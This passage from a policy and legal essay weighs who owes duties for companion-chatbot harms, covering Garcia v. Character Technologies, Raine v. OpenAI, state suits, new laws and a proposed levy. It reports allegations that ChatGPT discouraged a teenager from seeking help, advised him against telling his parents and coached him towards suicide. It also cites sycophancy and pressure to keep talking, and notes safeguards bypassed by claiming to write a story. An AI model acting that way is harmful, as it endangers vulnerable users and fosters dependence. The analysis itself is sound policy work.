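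Trusted Contact handles this conflict fairly well. The user chooses the contact in advance, gets a warning before any notification and keeps the transcript private. But this means the contact learns little. A brother who knows only that self-harm "came up" can't tell whether to send a message or drive over at once. OpenAI could let users decide at enrolment how much to share, since some would want their brother to know more.

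People also read chats for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal details. A user in crisis may accept that a trained reviewer will read her messages to decide whether to alert her brother, but she has less reason to accept that someone else will read them to improve a product. If OpenAI kept crisis conversations out of that work, it would lose some useful training material, but people in danger would have one less reason to keep quiet.

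## Who owes what: developers, the state and health services

A referral from a chatbot helps only if the developer's software detects that a user is in danger, a clinic has a free appointment, and someone has funded the clinic. If the user comes to harm, the developer, the clinic and its funder can each plausibly blame the others. Deciding what each owed the user requires a reason for assigning a duty to one party rather than another, and people who argue about chatbots often rely on different reasons.

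### Grounds for responsibility

The most familiar reason for assigning responsibility is that whoever creates a danger should remove it or pay for the damage. Another is that a company that earns money from an activity should bear its costs, even if it was careful, because otherwise its customers bear them. Responsibility can also go, regardless of fault, to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". Knowledge can create a duty too, since someone who sees a danger that others can't see should at least warn them. Governments and health services owe care to lonely people whatever technology exists and whoever caused the harm.

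Which party has the duty depends on both the ground and the harm.

| Ground | Harmful reply in a crisis | Emotional reliance | Loss of human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the risk | Developer | Developer, along with the user's circumstances | Often nobody in particular |
| Profits from it | Developer, but only slightly | Developer | Developer, if the time goes to its chatbot |
| Can prevent it most cheaply | Developer | Developer at first, clinicians once reliance is established | Councils, schools and employers |
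| Knows of it | Developer | Developer sees the use, family and friends see its effects | Family and friends |
| Owes care anyway | Health service | Health service | The state |

The developer is responsible on nearly every ground when a chatbot gives a harmful reply to someone in crisis. Its model produced the reply, and only the developer can test and change such replies before anyone reads them. Profit is the weakest ground in this case, because a company earns almost nothing from one conversation.

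Responsibility for emotional reliance is harder to assign. For example, the developer can see that a man talks to its chatbot every night, and his sister knows he has stopped answering her calls, but neither knows both facts.

People may lose human contact without anyone being at fault. An office worker who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague loses a little contact, but neither the worker nor OpenAI has done anything wrong. An employer or a council could create other occasions to meet, although it neither caused the loss nor profited from it.

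The American judge Learned Hand gave the comparison of costs a more exact form in 1947. By his rule, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution when

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose better crisis testing would cost a developer $1 million a year and remove a 20% yearly chance of a death, which a court values at $10 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, twice the cost of the tests, so omitting them would be negligent. Nobody can do the same calculation for lost friendships, because researchers don't know how likely a companion chatbot is to make someone lose a friend.

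Some writers would base the duty on the role a chatbot plays. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) argues that the makers of an AI that offers therapy should meet the same licensing and oversight rules as human therapists, and that an AI that interacts emotionally with children should carry a caregiver's duty of care. Zittrain and his co-authors in Issues would also base duties on the role a young user selects, and suggest that therapeutic support may need licensed human oversight. This approach works well when a company advertises therapy, but less well when someone gradually starts confiding in an assistant she opened to fix a spreadsheet, because neither she nor the company chose that role for it.

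### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts have so far dealt mainly with the first ground, causing the risk. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14.

Garcia blamed the app's design and treated the app as a defective product. This matters because, under strict liability, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries that its defective product causes even if it took reasonable care. Developers replied that holding them liable for a chatbot's words would restrict free speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

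In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed but declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. K&L Gates' legal summary *AI Product Liability* (2026) adds that she treated the mass-marketed app as a product and allowed claims against a company that had supplied underlying technology. A developer that licenses its model to a companion app may therefore share responsibility for harm the app causes.

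The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the claims could succeed. The case never reached a trial, which would have tested that account. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

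The settlement spared the families a trial. It also left other developers without a ruling on whether the app caused the death or which of its features, if any, were defective.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The main test of these questions is now a lawsuit in California. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son's death. They allege that he became psychologically dependent on ChatGPT, and that it discouraged him from seeking help and coached him towards suicide.

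OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, arguing in part that he was already vulnerable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the court needs the full picture, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

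OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT, saying he should not have used it without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing, and that ChatGPT had advised Adam against telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

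In February 2026, a judge grouped Raine with 11 other cases so that one court could handle their shared questions, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expect to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). More than a year after the Raines sued, the cases were still at an early stage.

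The court may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict liability generally applies to products, so if OpenAI wins this point, the plaintiffs would probably have to prove that the company was careless. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) identifies another likely defence in Section 230, a US law that protects online companies from liability for what other people post. That law fits a website that hosts users' comments better than a chatbot, which writes its own replies.

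### Whether vulnerability or misuse excuses a company

Evidence that Adam was already suicidal is relevant to whether ChatGPT made a difference, but it does not by itself rule out liability. Under a long-standing rule of injury law, defendants are responsible for the full harm they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones owes him for every fracture, even if a stronger man would have had only bruises. The Raines still have to prove that ChatGPT's replies contributed to their son's death.

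Adam's vulnerability also strengthens the case against OpenAI because the company learned of his risk factors from what he told ChatGPT. If ChatGPT really directed him to seek help more than 100 times, it had repeatedly detected signs of danger. OpenAI can argue that it met its duty to him by making those referrals. The court would then have to decide whether a company must do more when it sees its referrals fail.

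Manufacturers are generally not liable for misuse that they could not reasonably have foreseen, but they can easily foresee that a teenager might ignore a rule about parental consent. The defence that a user bypassed protective measures is weaker if the user only had to claim to be writing a story than if bypassing them took skill and persistence.

Claims about emotional reliance that do not involve a death are newer. In May 2026, Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI for psychological harm that he says ChatGPT caused him over several months. Tech Observer contrasts his complaint with the other coordinated cases, which mainly allege harm related to psychosis. Social media law offers some support for claims like Hebert's. Bernstein notes that in March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting and harming a minor.

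An adult who says that a chatbot made him dependent will have to identify a defect in the product. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to group the ChatGPT cases listed its memory for personal details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and round-the-clock availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". A court could call pressure to keep talking a defect without much difficulty, but it would be odd to call availability one, because that is what someone alone at three in the morning values most.

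### Suits by state governments

In October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit against OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent.

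These suits depend more on whether OpenAI's public statements matched what it knew than on whether its product caused harm. A state that sues over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's death, so a user's earlier illness is less useful to the defence. Nine state courts are considering similar claims and could rule differently.

Neither kind of suit can do much about isolation. A court may reduce what a company owes because other things contributed to the harm, but it cannot order a council that isn't part of the case to open a youth club. Plaintiffs sue over the product partly because they can bring a claim against the company, while they have no comparable claim against those responsible for the loss of meeting places in their town.

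### What laws require

Legislators have concentrated on the product too. The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Measure | Status | What it requires of companies | Money for social support |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Procedures for suicidal users, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and break reminders for minors | None |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Procedures for suicidal users and regular notices that the chatbot isn't human | Fines go to suicide prevention |
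| GUARD Act (United States) | Senate bill introduced in October 2025 | Age checks and no AI companions for minors | None |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since February 2025, disclosure duty since August 2026 | Disclosure of AI, and no manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people that causes significant harm | None |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force, but covers only some chatbots | Action on illegal content and protection of children | None |
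| China's rules on humanlike AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Prompts to pause after two hours, human help in a suicidal crisis, and no designs meant to replace social contact | None |

Only New York's law provides any money for people in distress. That money goes into a fund, and only when a company breaks the law.

The American measures differ most in how they treat children. SB 243 lets minors use companion chatbots but requires reminders and bans sexual content. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying that the state could not prepare young people for AI by preventing them from using it. New York's lawmakers went further in June 2026, when both houses passed S 9051, which would prohibit companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still has to go to the governor, despite the headline of Tech Times' *New York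 Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

The US House of Representatives approved a package of online child-safety bills in June 2026, but differences with the Senate leave its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August, some of them aimed at chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A separate Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, deals with reliance more directly. Its sponsor, John Curtis, says it responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

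Which products a law covers may matter as much as the duties it imposes. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules to exempt some of their key products. If general-purpose assistants were exempt, the rules could fail to cover most use of chatbots for companionship.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators copy ineffective approaches from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans. Different rules in each state would also make compliance harder without protecting children much better. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. That approach suits crises, where harm is easiest to document,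 but waiting for documented harm will delay protection for children who lose friendships gradually.

The Bennett School argued in October 2025 that European laws written for other purposes leave gaps in the regulation of companion chatbots. The EU's limits on emotion recognition cover biometric data, such as facial expressions, but not what someone types. The AI Act bans AI that exploits a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" and causes significant harm, but it is unclear whether loneliness counts as such a situation. The UK's Online Safety Act covers companion chatbots when they let users share content, so a private conversation can fall outside it. In February 2026, the UK government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but a chatbot can encourage dependence without producing anything illegal.

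The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also treats software as a product, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured user will still have to prove a defect and a causal link, but the company won't be able to avoid strict liability by calling its chatbot a service.

Few of these rules do much for adults outside a crisis. Bernstein sees more promise in a duty of loyalty, which some American state bills would impose. It would bar companies from prioritizing keeping users online over their wellbeing. A broad version would cover adults and wouldn't need updating each time companies found a new way to keep users online. But someone would have to judge what serves a user's wellbeing, and a regulator may disagree with a contented user.

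### Making companies pay for prevention

A levy would make chatbot companies contribute to social interventions as well as fix their products. Great Britain already has one for gambling. Since April 2025, licensed gambling companies have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, with online betting and casinos paying the highest rate. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Under the earlier voluntary system, companies largely chose how much to give and to whom, so charities treating gambling harms depended on the industry's goodwill.

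Even at a rate of 1.1%, a companion app with $100 million in annual revenue would contribute $1.1 million. Kahlon and colleagues' callers received $27 for each person they called over a month, so this would cover stipends for a month of calls to about 40,000 people, before the cost of staff.

The main argument for a levy is that companies selling companionship profit from loneliness, even if they make nobody lonelier. Legislators therefore wouldn't have to wait for researchers to settle whether chatbots displace friends.

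But the comparison with gambling is imperfect. A gambling company's revenue is the money its customers lose, so it gives a rough measure of the harm. Subscription revenue from a companion app doesn't, because a user who is dependent on the app pays the same as one who uses it to practise asking someone to dinner. Companies could also pass the cost on to customers, many of them lonely, though at 1.1% this would add only 11 cents to a $10 subscription.

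Deciding what to levy is harder. A levy on companion apps alone would miss the general-purpose assistants used by most people who seek company from a chatbot, while one on OpenAI's whole revenue would mostly tax coding and office work. Charging for hours of companion use would be fairer, but somebody would have to classify private conversations, and the company would have a reason to label emotional conversations as writing assistance.

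Governments could also use the new money to replace their own spending, leaving lonely people no better off. Companies might cite the levy as proof that they had met their obligations, even while keeping a harmful feature. Legislators can prevent that by keeping the safety rules separate, so that paying the levy is never a defence for breaking them.

If regulation led people to give up companion chatbots, a levy on the products would raise less money, but many of those people would still be lonely. Gambling is different because people who gamble less also need less treatment for it, so the need falls along with the levy. A chatbot levy is therefore better suited to treating chatbot dependence and paying for independent research than to funding libraries, befriending schemes or bus routes, which need money from general taxation.

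Public bodies could instead try to recover their costs in court, but a recent ruling makes that look unpromising in California. In November 2026, an appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts that had sued social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. If schools want AI companies to help pay for counsellors, they may have to ask legislators.

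### When each side blames the other

Supporters of product safeguards fear that focusing on loneliness will let companies avoid responsibility. OpenAI's defence in Raine shows how this could happen. A court does need to know about a user's history to decide what caused his death, but a prior illness would not mean that the company had no duty to test its chatbot's replies.

Supporters of social interventions have the opposite fear, that regulating chatbots will become a substitute for tackling loneliness. A chatbot law costs the treasury almost nothing, and a minister can announce it as action on loneliness. Even if California enforces SB 243 fully, the law won't give anyone a new place to meet people. Health services, too, can say that chatbots are a matter for regulators while leaving patients on a waiting list with only a chatbot to talk to.

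Giving one party more responsibility doesn't generally leave less for the other, as both fears assume. If two lifeguards watch a swimmer drown, neither can excuse himself by blaming the other. Injury law is similar in many places, where a person harmed by two careless companies can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

Dementia shows why developers' duty to make artificial companions safe and society's duty to provide human care can't replace each other. Residents would still need someone to wash and feed them if a robot were perfectly honest, and even a devoted carer could not stop a badly designed robot from deceiving them at night. A fellow of the Gerontological Society of America points out in Issues that informed consent means nothing if a person cannot understand that the companion is a machine. In one study cited there, 69% of older adults were uncomfortable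 with being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. The gerontologist therefore wants both independently enforced safety standards and a sustained commitment to human caregiving.

When a company, a ministry and a health service share duties, the work may go undone because each waits for the others, even if all three have signed a statement about working together. To prevent this, each needs a task that outsiders can check and that doesn't depend on what the others do.

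### An isolated adult who chats for five hours a day

A hypothetical 50-year-old man lives alone, works from home and last saw a friend four months ago. He talks to a companion app for five hours a day, pays a monthly fee and says he enjoys it. He is not suicidal, deluded or otherwise in crisis.

Most of the laws above would hardly affect him. California's break reminders are for minors. Under New York's law, the app would notify him at the start and again after three hours that the companion isn't human, which he already knows. China's draft rules would have the app prompt him to pause after two hours. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people would protect him only if the app had caused or was likely to cause him significant harm, and nobody has shown that it has.

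The grounds for responsibility suggest that he is owed more.

| Ground | Developer | The state | Health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the risk | Remove features that prolong his use against his wishes | Repair any cuts that left him without places to go | Nothing, unless it turned him away |
| Profits from it | Contribute to research and treatment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can prevent harm most cheaply | Let him see his total hours and set his own limit | Keep affordable places to meet within reach | Ask about chatbots at his next appointment |
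| Knows of it | Ask whether he is happy with how much he uses the app | Find out how many people live like this | Follow up if he says he is lonely |
| Owes care anyway | Nothing beyond honest and fair dealing | Fund services he could join | Offer help that he is free to refuse |

On the first ground, what the developer owes him depends on how much its design adds to his use, which may be less than the full five hours. Nobody knows how much it adds in his case, but the company could estimate the average across users with a randomised trial of a plainer version.

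The developer can't tell a lonely man's five hours with a companion chatbot from those of a novelist with a large family. It therefore has reason to ask him how things are going, but not to decide that he is ill or lock him out. A lockout would take away his evening company without replacing it. If the developer plans to change or retire the companion, it owes him good notice, because it encouraged his attachment. If it switched from subscriptions to advertising, which rewards longer use, it would have a stronger duty to contribute and there would be a stronger case for outside checks on its design.

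The state owes lonely people places to meet others and a way to get there, whether or not they use them. It can provide both without reading their chats. Adults are entitled to prefer a chatbot to a social activity such as a choir, so the state should not treat that choice as an offence against public health.

The health service can do little for him until he uses it. If he sees a doctor about his back, she can ask whether he talks to a chatbot, whom else he talks to and whether he would like that to change. If he would, she owes him more than a list of clubs, which was not enough for people in the PALS trial. She might offer a group programme, or someone to go with him the first few times. If he says he is content, she can leave the offer open.
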